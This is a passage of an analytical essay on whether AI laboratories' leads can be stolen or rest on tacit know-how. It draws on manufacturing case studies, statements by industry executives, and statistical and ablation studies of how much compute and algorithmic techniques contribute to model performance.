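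GM had much more trouble on its own. It sent managers to work at NUMMI and then moved them to other plants, where they were often alone among colleagues who saw no reason to change. Jeffrey Liker, a scholar of Toyota's methods, told the radio program This American Life in 2010 about a GM executive who ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The photographs couldn't show why workers trusted their managers enough to stop the line. Szulanski also mentions GM's great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions. GM did eventually improve, but it took roughly two decades.

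NUMMI supports the view that a method is hard to learn by observing it. It also suggests that know-how transfers well when enough of the people who have it move with it and are in charge. Toyota's managers transferred their system to a foreign country and a skeptical workforce in less time than GM took to move it between two of its own plants.

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and small differences between factories reduce the share of chips that work. When Intel, the American chip maker, moved a process from its development site to a new factory, engineers there used to adjust and improve it, and production suffered. Intel therefore adopted a rule it calls "Copy Exactly". McDonald (1998) explains in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that the new factory must copy everything that might affect the process, down to fine details, unless that is physically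 impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. McDonald reports that new factories then matched the original's results much sooner.

Intel's rule gets around causal ambiguity. Its engineers couldn't predict which differences between factories would matter, so they removed as many as they could. They could do this only because Intel owned the original factory, so they could measure it and talk to the people who ran it, which a chip maker working from stolen designs can't do.

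### The lead of an AI laboratory as organizational capital

These ideas suggest that if a laboratory's lead rested mainly on organizational capital, much of it would consist of small, unremarkable choices about data, model design and hardware that work well only in combination. If a training run depends on 50 such choices, and a rival working from a description has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is about 8%. Even with a 99% chance for each choice, it is only 61%.

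On average, though, the rival in the first case has made only two or three mistakes. If a failed run reveals them, the rival can fix them one at a time and will soon catch up. If the mistakes mask one another, or appear only in very large runs, finding them could take months of compute. Know-how therefore protects a lead mostly to the extent that failures are hard to diagnose.

The laboratory would also have what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If one laboratory's ideas work one time in five and another's one time in ten, the first gets twice as many improvements from the same experimental compute. Taste looks much like the skill of Polanyi's doctors, which comes from practice and which they can only partly explain.

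Infrastructure is partly code and partly people who know what to do when it breaks, because an alert is useful only to someone who knows how to respond to it.

A laboratory also has records of its failed experiments, which save it from repeating them. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that firms must build up critical resources of this kind over time because they can't buy them. They also describe "time compression diseconomies", in which a firm that tries to build up in one year what took its rival several must spend more or end up with less. A laboratory that doubles its experiments for a year may still learn less than one that works at the normal rate for two, because researchers often need one experiment's result to plan the next.

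This picture fits much of what people say about frontier training. But it comes from factories, and AI laboratories differ from factories in at least three ways that matter here.

Staff at the leading AI laboratories move around much more, so individuals' skills should have spread among these laboratories by now. Nelson and Winter would expect a few experienced hires to help a new and mostly inexperienced team much more than one that already works well, and so to help a newcomer more than another frontier laboratory. People can also rebuild the organization they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2024 its models rivaled OpenAI's. This took about three years and billions of dollars, which suggests that a group can take a great deal of know-how with it but needs time to put it to use.

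Laboratories also replace their methods within months, whereas a car plant may keep the same basic system for decades, so stolen AI secrets go out of date sooner. Szulanski notes that even inside one firm, people often need months to decide whether a practice is worth transferring. By then an AI method may be obsolete. Rapid change also makes the leader's know-how less valuable, because an engineer's feel for last year's chips and model designs is worth less this year, and a newcomer has less to catch up on. The ability to find the next method keeps its value, and it depends more on taste and on how well people work together than on any particular routine. Nelson and Winter's theory applies less well here, because it describes a firm that repeats what it did yesterday, which frontier laboratories seldom do.

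The most important difference is that much of a laboratory's work is software. Intel needed a strict rule and the cooperation of two factories to make a good copy, while anyone with access to a code repository can copy it perfectly. If the repository includes the settings and logs of past runs, the thief has something close to a template. He can repeat a small run, compare his numbers with the originals and see where they begin to differ. The 50 choices are in the files, including those nobody thought worth mentioning and those whose importance nobody understands.

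Model weights carry some of their makers' skill with them. Nelson and Winter remark in a footnote that a complex machine may embody what amounts to tacit knowledge, because it does the job and nobody can explain how. This fairly describes a trained model.

If the know-how theory is right, a laboratory is therefore better protected against a careless conversation than against the theft of its files. But a thief with different chips or a smaller cluster still has to change the stolen code, and each change may disrupt a design choice that worked only on the original machines. The thief then needs people who understand why the code is written the way it is, and the fastest way to get them is to hire them from the laboratory that wrote it.

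## What people inside the laboratories say

People who work at a laboratory are best placed to say what a rival would gain from hiring its staff or stealing its files, and several have discussed this in public. One honest witness is enough to establish that some short technique is worth a fortune, but such testimony is much weaker evidence of how much of a lead comes from techniques like that and how much from know-how. An executive who says that the company's lead is mostly know-how has probably never measured it, and outsiders can't check.

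The speakers also have conflicting interests. A company that wants the government to help guard its secrets has reason to describe them as short, valuable and easy to steal, but when it wants money from investors, it has reason to describe an advantage that no departing employee could take with them. An executive can say both without lying by choosing a different example for each audience.

### Amodei's two statements

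Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has attributed frontier leads both to stealable secrets and to diffuse know-how. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he listed help against industrial espionage among the things his company wanted from the new American administration. He said that among the industry's algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and thought they might be succeeding.

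In August 2025 John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, reminded Amodei of the phrase on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Collison asked how an AI company could keep a commercial lead when its employees carry its intellectual property home every evening. Amodei replied that this was true of some things, but that as the field matured it was becoming "more about know-how and ability to build complex objects". Simple ideas, such as a small change to the Transformer, "tend to be independently discovered or anyone knows them before too long". He thought techniques that were hard to engineer or took know-how were much easier to defend, because that knowledge tends to be held collectively and is harder to leak.

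Each answer suited its occasion. At the Council, he was asking for protection. On the podcast, the conversation turned within minutes to how he pitches Anthropic to investors. He argued that AI models are not interchangeable, just as one chef can't exactly reproduce another's cake. But he also told Collison, without being pressed, that secrets still leak, which investors would not want to hear.

The two statements mostly describe different assets, so they don't contradict each other, and Amodei never withdrew the first. They are in tension over how long a secret keeps its value. If rivals soon find simple ideas for themselves, a secret worth $100 million may be worth very little within months. Amodei didn't mention independent discovery when he asked for the government's help, and it would have weakened his case.

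He did give the Council an example, though in answer to a different question. OpenAI had developed the first reasoning models, such as o1, and Anthropic had since made its own. He told Collison that these models involved nothing more than trial-and-error learning applied to a language model. So one of the most important advances of the period could be stated in one sentence, much as the former insider Aschenbrenner had predicted, and a rival soon had it too.

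Anthropic's practices may be more informative than what its chief executive says about its lead. According to Amodei, the company tells staff only the secrets they need to know, as an intelligence agency would, and works hard to retain them. Restricting access makes most sense for secrets that one person could carry away. Retaining staff protects both secrets and know-how. Anthropic evidently thinks it has some of each, but this account of its practices comes from Amodei, and he gave no figures to support his claim that it has the best retention rate of any AI company.

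### What a $100 million secret is worth

Amodei didn't explain the $100 million figure, but he plausibly meant the money a technique saves. For example, a technique that cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10% would save the laboratory $100 million.

Saving $100 million is substantial, but it gives a laboratory only a small lead. Amodei told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10% saving equals slightly less than a month of progress. If the run costs $10 billion, $100 million is only 1%, which equals less than three days.

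Twenty such secrets, each cutting the compute needed by a further 10%, would let a laboratory manage with about an eighth of the compute, a lead of roughly a year and a half. The phrase therefore supports the idea that a lead rests on secrets only if a laboratory has many of them and can keep them for a long time. Amodei didn't say how many there are, and even twenty is more than a spy could pick up in a short conversation.

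An earlier remark suggests that progress may well come in steps of this sort. In early 2025 he told the podcast host Jordan Schneider that in some weeks Anthropic makes its models about 20% more efficient to run. If training improved in similar steps, about eight of them would produce a fourfold gain. Eight a year is more than a couple of breakthroughs, but a well-placed employee might still know them all.

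Schneider also asked how much tacit knowledge a Chinese company would need to make full use of stolen weights. Amodei said running the model would not be difficult, but using it to develop the next model would be "substantially more difficult", because the original company had optimized it for a different cluster. He said this weeks before he spoke of secrets a few lines long, so his emphasis on know-how in August was not a change of mind.

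In early 2026 he went further in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he had believed since 2017 that clever techniques don't "matter very much" and that only about seven things do. They include the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep getting better at. The last two concern numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from going wrong.

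The claims that a few lines of code could be worth $100 million and that techniques matter little are more compatible than they seem. A fix for instability may be very short, and without it a laboratory could waste a whole training run. A technique worth $100 million can also matter little beside a budget of many billions. His low opinion of techniques is harder to reconcile with his own estimate that better methods cut costs fourfold a year, unless most of that reduction comes from many small improvements.

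He also told Patel that he expects only three or four companies to remain at the frontier. Someone offering a newcomer $100 billion, he said, would have to bet that it could also learn to do everything the existing companies do. Patel had asked how the laboratories would make a profit, so Amodei had good reason to describe high barriers to entry. When Patel objected that few technologies spread as fast as AI algorithms, Amodei replied that coding was moving quickly but that some other parts of AI research were not. This doesn't really answer the objection, which was about how quickly results spread once somebody has them.

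Amodei has been most consistent about chips. He told the Council that export controls were the most important policy for American national security, and espionage came third on his list. Aschenbrenner puts secrets ahead of export controls, so although both worry about theft, they disagree about what China lacks most.

### Two accounts from OpenAI

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who still worked there in May 2024, said that know-how matters in post-training, the work that turns a newly trained model into a useful assistant. When Patel asked whether skill at this work would protect a company from competitors, Schulman called it "something of a moat". He said post-training was very complex and took many skilled people, a great deal of accumulated research, and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge".

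Schulman then gave a reason to doubt the moat. A smaller company can distill a leader's model or use it to judge its own model's answers, and he thought this "catches you up to a large extent". He didn't think the bigger companies were doing it, because it would break the terms of service and hurt their pride. Schulman had an interest in describing his own work as difficult, so his admission that others could copy much of it deserves more weight than his claims that it is difficult.

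Companies train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and these choices reflect preferences that are hard to put into an instruction manual. Schulman guessed that someone could condense a large set of these choices into a shorter document that kept most of the ideas. If he is right, people could write down some of the know-how in post-training once they had collected enough examples.

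A later exchange at OpenAI suggests that know-how can also end up in software. According to *OpenAI engineers* (Fedotkin, 2025), GPT-4, released in March 2023, took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's resources. Two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked his engineers how many people they would need to train it again from scratch, and they said between five and ten.

Nobody tested this estimate, and it flatters OpenAI by making its progress look fast. But if it is even roughly right, most of the effort that went into GPT-4 was needed only once. The five or ten people would be OpenAI staff with the company's code and machines, including what it had built for its later model GPT-4.5. Ten good engineers at a rival without the code would be in a very different position. If the rival stole the code, it might need surprisingly few people to repeat the work, though by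 then the model would be two years old.

### What the companies said about DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people at several laboratories tried to explain how a Chinese company had nearly caught up. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. The claim suited OpenAI, because a rival that had to copy its models would be less of a threat than one that could build its own.

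Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had built new ideas on other people's published work. The claim suited Meta, which had been releasing its own open-weight models.

DeepSeek denied having copied OpenAI. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher named Tunstall said he couldn't rule out completely that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's published recipe, and their results suggested that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs. These results are better evidence than anything the companies said because they come from testing the method, but they can't establish whether DeepSeek used those outputs.

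DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been funding, "but the export control on advanced chips", according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. He mentioned neither missing secrets nor a lack of skill, but mentioning either would have been awkward, since ChinaTalk reports that he wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams were capable of "hardcore innovation".

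Liang and Amodei therefore agree that chips are what China lacks. Their agreement is less convincing because both have an interest in saying so. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, and Liang's company has an obvious reason to complain about controls that hold it back.

Amodei's praise for DeepSeek is harder to explain by self-interest alone. He told the Council that it was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He could use this to argue for tighter controls, but he also conceded by saying it that the know-how he later described as hard to leak already existed outside the United States. Wendy Chang, a policy analyst and former software engineer quoted by UTS, noted that many of DeepSeek's methods were not new, but combining them successfully was a remarkable feat. On her account, DeepSeek succeeded largely through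 know-how it developed itself.

### What a new employee would learn

In a May 2026 post, Redwood Research tried to quantify the advantage of having inside information. Buck Shlegeris, the post's main author, guesses that a job at a frontier company would be as informative as a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. The comparison includes rumors and other semi-public information as well as what companies publish.

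Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure estimates how useful the information would be to someone trying to make AI safer, and a competitor would want different things. He cares most about how companies train their models to behave and whether their leaders can be trusted. He cares little about the detailed settings of a training run, which could save a rival months of experiments. If the figure did apply to rivals, it would be a strong argument against valuable secrets, because 2.5 months is equivalent to about 1.3x in compute at the rate of progress Aschenbrenner uses.

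The same caution applies to his ranking. He puts algorithms and model design last among the kinds of inside knowledge, partly because he doubts that the companies have many big secrets and partly because such secrets would seldom change how he thinks about safety. Only the first reason is relevant to whether a lead can be stolen. He adds in a footnote that developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities are.

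He is an unusual outsider because he often talks to researchers at the leading companies, and some of them occasionally tell him what sound like important trade secrets. The 2.5-month gap remains even with this information, so it would probably be larger for a developer in another country with fewer contacts in San Francisco.

The number is a guess. Shlegeris says it is close to the median view of the company employees he has asked, but he asked them informally and would like someone to do a proper survey. As an outsider, he also has some motive to believe that he isn't missing much.

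His exceptions are more informative than his average because they are specific secrets that mattered. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models quiet for about ten months before it released o1, which shows that a company can sometimes keep a simple and very valuable idea to itself for that long. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. This fits Amodei's remark that several laboratories tend to find the same simple ideas, though Shlegeris doesn't say whether the two companies reached the result independently.

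Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method behind its reasoning models. This is hearsay, but it points to a limit on what any insider can say about a lead, since insiders know what their own company has found but often have to guess which of those findings their rivals lack.

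## Statistical estimates of the proprietary share

Outsiders can estimate how much a laboratory gains from its secrets by comparing its models' scores with those of other models that used the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but also find that some developers use compute dozens of times more efficiently than others.

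The trade press focused mostly on the result about compute. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that progress comes primarily from massive computing power, not secret techniques. This fairly summarizes the paper's main claim, but that claim has less bearing on leads than it seems to, and it depends heavily on some doubtful compute figures.

### How the regression works

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. The authors convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to what is missing from it. A score of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.8 and 90% becomes about 2.2. They then fit this equation:

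ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, c is its training compute and β₀ is a constant. The other terms are:

- δ, the effect of the period in which the model came out, which stands for progress that all developers share;
- ν, the effect of the developer, which the authors call its "secret sauce";
- ε, whatever is left over for the individual model.

The compute coefficient β is 0.789, so a model with ten times the compute gains 0.789 in log-odds. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

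To make a developer effect ν easier to interpret, the authors convert it into M, the factor by which compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. Since ν = β × log₁₀(M), M = 10^(ν/β). DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, measured against a group of small developers. Dividing by β = 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so DeepSeek gets as much from its compute as a small developer would get from 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives an M of about 60. M is a compute-equivalent gain for a whole company, whereas Davidson and colleagues calculated one for a single technique.

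These factors are so large partly because scores rise slowly with compute. If it takes ten times the compute to raise a score from 50% to 69%, then any other cause of that 19-point difference also counts as a factor of ten.

### What compute explains

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between developers explain 14% to 18%. Compute, developer and period together leave almost half of the variation unexplained.

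Shared progress amounted to a 7.5x gain between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5x a year, close to the rate Aschenbrenner uses. But the estimate for the middle period is already slightly above 7.5x, so the study doesn't show steady progress at that rate.

For the frontier, the authors compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

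The figure of 80% to 90% comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's own score. It attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These percentages depend on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce both if it starts at around 10^18 FLOP, less than a billionth of GPT-4.5's assumed compute. If it started at 10^24 FLOP, compute's share for GPT-4.5 would be about 73%.

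More important, a lead is a gap between rivals at the same time. If two laboratories each release a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in the same month, the terms for compute and period are identical for both, so the whole difference between their scores must come from the developer and the individual model. This would be true even if compute explained 88% of each score.

The result matters more for a rival that is short of chips, because with a tenth of the leader's compute it would need to be ten times as efficient to match the leader. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, and they agree with Amodei and Epoch AI on this.

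Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and developer effects contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. Stolen methods might therefore be more useful to a thief who wanted to build models of modest ability with little compute than to one who wanted to overtake OpenAI.

### Forty-fold differences within a company

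The study's most surprising result is how much compute efficiency varies between models from the same developer. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after controlling for developer and period. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186.

If this spread is real, it counts against the idea that these companies have simple recipes. A company that knew a two-sentence trick for making models ten times as efficient would presumably use it in every model, so its models would be about equally efficient. A laboratory that can't repeat its own best result has no reliable recipe for a spy to steal. It would resemble Lippman and Rumelt's lucky plants, whose owners don't know which of their choices made them efficient.

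But the spread probably exaggerates how unpredictable training is. A factor of 41 corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds, or the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. A company that builds one model for programming and another for general use could easily see a gap that large between them on a test of general knowledge. The regression also estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole two and a half years. If a company found a valuable secret halfway through, its early models would fall below its average and its later ones above, and the discovery would look like inconsistency. The paper acknowledges that the model-specific term picks up such changes.

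Errors in the compute figures end up in the same term. Among the factories Syverson studied, the plant at the 90th percentile was 1.92 times as productive as the one at the 10th, and the plants often had different owners. A spread twenty times larger within single companies is hard to attribute to skill alone.

### Doubts about the compute figures

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × tokens. Developers of open models usually publish both quantities. For 16 mostly closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they admit are very uncertain.

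Alan D. Thompson (2026), who runs the site and isn't the Neil Thompson of the study, says he bases these estimates on prices, the chips a company has, rumors, private tips and test scores. The tests include MMLU-Pro, which makes the study partly circular. If he infers that a model is large because it scores well, the regression will find that large models score well. His estimates can still be accurate. He put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive gave the same number.

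The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27), is almost certainly too high. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of up to 5 trillion parameters. At that size, the study's figure implies about 130 trillion tokens of training text, more than four times what the main public scrape of the web contains after simple deduplication.

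The available chips also suggest a lower number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the usual format for training, so even the top of both ranges, with every chip at full speed throughout, gives only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. In a post quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had early access to the model, wrote that it used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about a nineteenth of the study's figure. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is lower still, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it inferred this from test scores and rates the precision as low.

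The choice makes a big difference to the frontier result. The table shows the share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that compute would explain under each figure. The last column uses the lower coefficient, 0.467, that Mertens and colleagues found when they kept only the larger models from major developers.

| Compute for GPT-4.5 | Basis | Explained, all-models coefficient | Explained, large-models coefficient |
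|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP | Mertens and colleagues | 115% | 68% |
| 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Ten times GPT-4 | 75% | 45% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI, from test scores | 59% | 35% |

The lower percentages are probably too low. If closed models used less compute than estimated, the same rise in scores came from a smaller rise in compute, and a new regression would likely give a higher coefficient on compute. Even so, compute could have accounted for much less than the whole improvement.

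Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and report that compute still dominates. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%. In log-odds, compute adds 1.5 to its improvement over Llama 2 70B, shared progress adds 0.7, and the developer and model terms together subtract 1.0. These parts add up to 1.2, but the table lists a total of 2.5 and the two models' scores imply about 1.8, so the table contains an error.

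A bigger problem is that the check relies on another doubtful figure, the study's estimate of 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The formula gives that result when all 671 billion of the model's parameters are counted, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI doesn't include DeepSeek-V3 in its list of models above 10^25. On the smaller figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute would explain roughly 0.5 of the improvement in log-odds, less than shared progress does. This doesn't prove that compute matters less than efficiency, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would change the coefficients too, but it leaves the check giving little reassurance.

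### Which developers are more efficient

The study is least informative about the companies whose secrets matter most. In its central estimates, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic about 9 times and xAI about 13 times, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% range for OpenAI runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of a small developer.

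The precise estimates are for Microsoft and Nvidia, both at about 60x, and neither company had the best model at any point in the comparison. Nvidia also falls from first place to last when the sample includes only the larger models from major developers. A developer effect therefore varies with the sample, whereas it would stay the same if it measured a secret that the company used in every model it trained.

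Epoch AI's list of large models provides a second, cruder estimate. Its researchers fitted curves of test scores against compute to guess how much compute closed models used. They checked the method on models whose compute they already knew. If the method overestimates the compute of one of these models, that model must have used its compute unusually well.

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute guessed from scores | Implied efficiency |
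|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7x |

The estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, so only DeepSeek's result stands out, and even that could be an error. The gaps are much smaller than 60x, probably because Epoch AI fitted its curves only to fairly efficient models and not to hundreds of small developers' efforts. A 4.6x gap would still amount to about 16 months at Aschenbrenner's rate. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company with fewer chips, would hold that lead, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that China mainly lacks good methods.

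### The missing reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. They report that frontier progress appears less dependent on scale when these models are included, though compute remains the largest factor.

The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the best-known example of a valuable secret. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the new training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with post-training spending unchanged at $2 million. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate, and it varies with the test. If it is about right, this one idea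 produced a larger gain than the 7.5x that the study credits to all shared progress over its whole period.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, after the study's data end, beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search and very likely used less training compute. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, including spending on the experiments needed to make the new methods work.

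### Secrets and skill in the same number

A developer effect measures how efficient a company is without showing why, so better data alone would not settle whether a spy could steal a lead. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the effect may include fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence". A spy could memorize a fine-tuning strategy or copy a dataset, and a rival could imitate a teacher model through distillation without breaking in. Engineering excellence is what people mean when they attribute leads to diffuse know-how. Any one of these four could account for an entire 10x effect.

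Distillation also distorts the measurement. The formula counts only the tokens that a model itself trained on, so when a company distills a large model into a small one, the formula leaves out the large model's compute. Some of the apparent proprietary advantage in small models may come from that uncounted compute.

The comparison group has a similar flaw. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. When an enthusiast adapts one of Meta's models, the result enters the data with Meta's compute and much of Meta's skill. The "small developers" the study uses as its baseline are therefore already using what large companies know, so the study probably understates those companies' advantage over someone starting from nothing.

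The compute term may also include some know-how. Training a very large model requires the ability to run a very large cluster for months, but the regression attributes the resulting score to compute. Techniques whose gains grow with compute, like those that Gundlach and colleagues identified, would likewise raise the compute coefficient instead of being counted as progress. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the coefficient change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if developers had found such techniques, but the margin of error on the increase is larger than the increase. Researchers have to train models with and without a technique at several sizes to measure how much of its value depends on scale.

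## Experiments on whether algorithmic gains need compute

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on very small language models to find out how much each of the main techniques of 2012 to 2023 had contributed to AI progress, and whether the contributions grew with compute. They write a technique's gain at compute C as f(C). If f(C) is large only in big training runs, the technique is of little use to a thief who can't afford one.

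### Removing techniques one at a time

The researchers began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. They replaced one newer component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text.

| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
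|---|---|---|
| Normalizing a layer's inputs | Normalizing its outputs | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05x |

A spy could memorize this whole table in a few minutes, but no single row gives even a twofold gain. The gains also overlap. When the researchers put four of the older components back at once, they measured a difference of 1.33x, while multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55x. They also measured a 7.9x gain for the modern model over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language before the Transformer, compared with 21.7x from multiplication.

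Their explanation is that parts of a system suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so judging by that swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The experiments show fairly clearly that gains overlap, but not by how much. All the newer components together gave a 1.33x gain when the researchers fitted lines through many training runs, but 2.7x when they compared individual runs. Losing the newer normalization alone reduces the gain by a factor of 1.87. If the 1.33x estimate is right, a rival who copied everything except the normalization would do worse than one who copied nothing, which would be good evidence for the know-how view. The 2.7x estimate doesn't have this implication.

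### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether scale mattered, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They assumed that no model can get its loss below 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^α

For the Transformer, A is 86.2 and α is −0.093. For the LSTM, they are 39.7 and −0.067, so its loss falls more slowly as compute rises. Setting the two losses equal gives a Transformer advantage of roughly f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the advantage. It is 7.9x at a target loss of 5.3 (the same measurement cited above) and 29x at a harder target of 4.4.

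The other technique whose gain grew was Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from published formulas and did not test it by experiment. With ten times the compute, a developer following the older Kaplan rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer would increase both about threefold. The two rules give almost the same result in small runs but very different results in large ones.

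They then extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM comes to about 3,360x, made up roughly as follows:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x.

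The 3,360x figure is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest model in the study took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 60,000 in compute. Even the 29x seems to depend partly on extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that target and the largest LSTM had about 10^17. An error of a quarter in the difference between the two exponents could put the total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. If that loss is allowed to vary, the range widens to between 17x and 2.16 million x. The two changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, so the finding that progress is concentrated is much more reliable than the 3,360x figure.

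Some of an idea's apparent advantage may come from accumulated know-how about using it. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between the two. In their own experiments, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent unless they used small batches of data.

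### What the concentration implies

Each of the two ideas can be described in a short conversation. But every serious developer has used the Transformer since Google published it in 2017, so it can't explain why one laboratory is ahead of another today, though it can explain why laboratories with more compute have gained more from the same public idea.

The result also weakens Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, in which each year of secret progress is worth about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2x. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had kept one modern design and only made it larger each year, its efficiency would have seemed to grow by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. Nobody would have discovered anything, so there would have been nothing new to steal. If the usual estimate includes all of that 63%, new ideas contribute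 about 1.9x a year instead of 3.2x, and a company that kept a year of them secret would have a correspondingly smaller lead.

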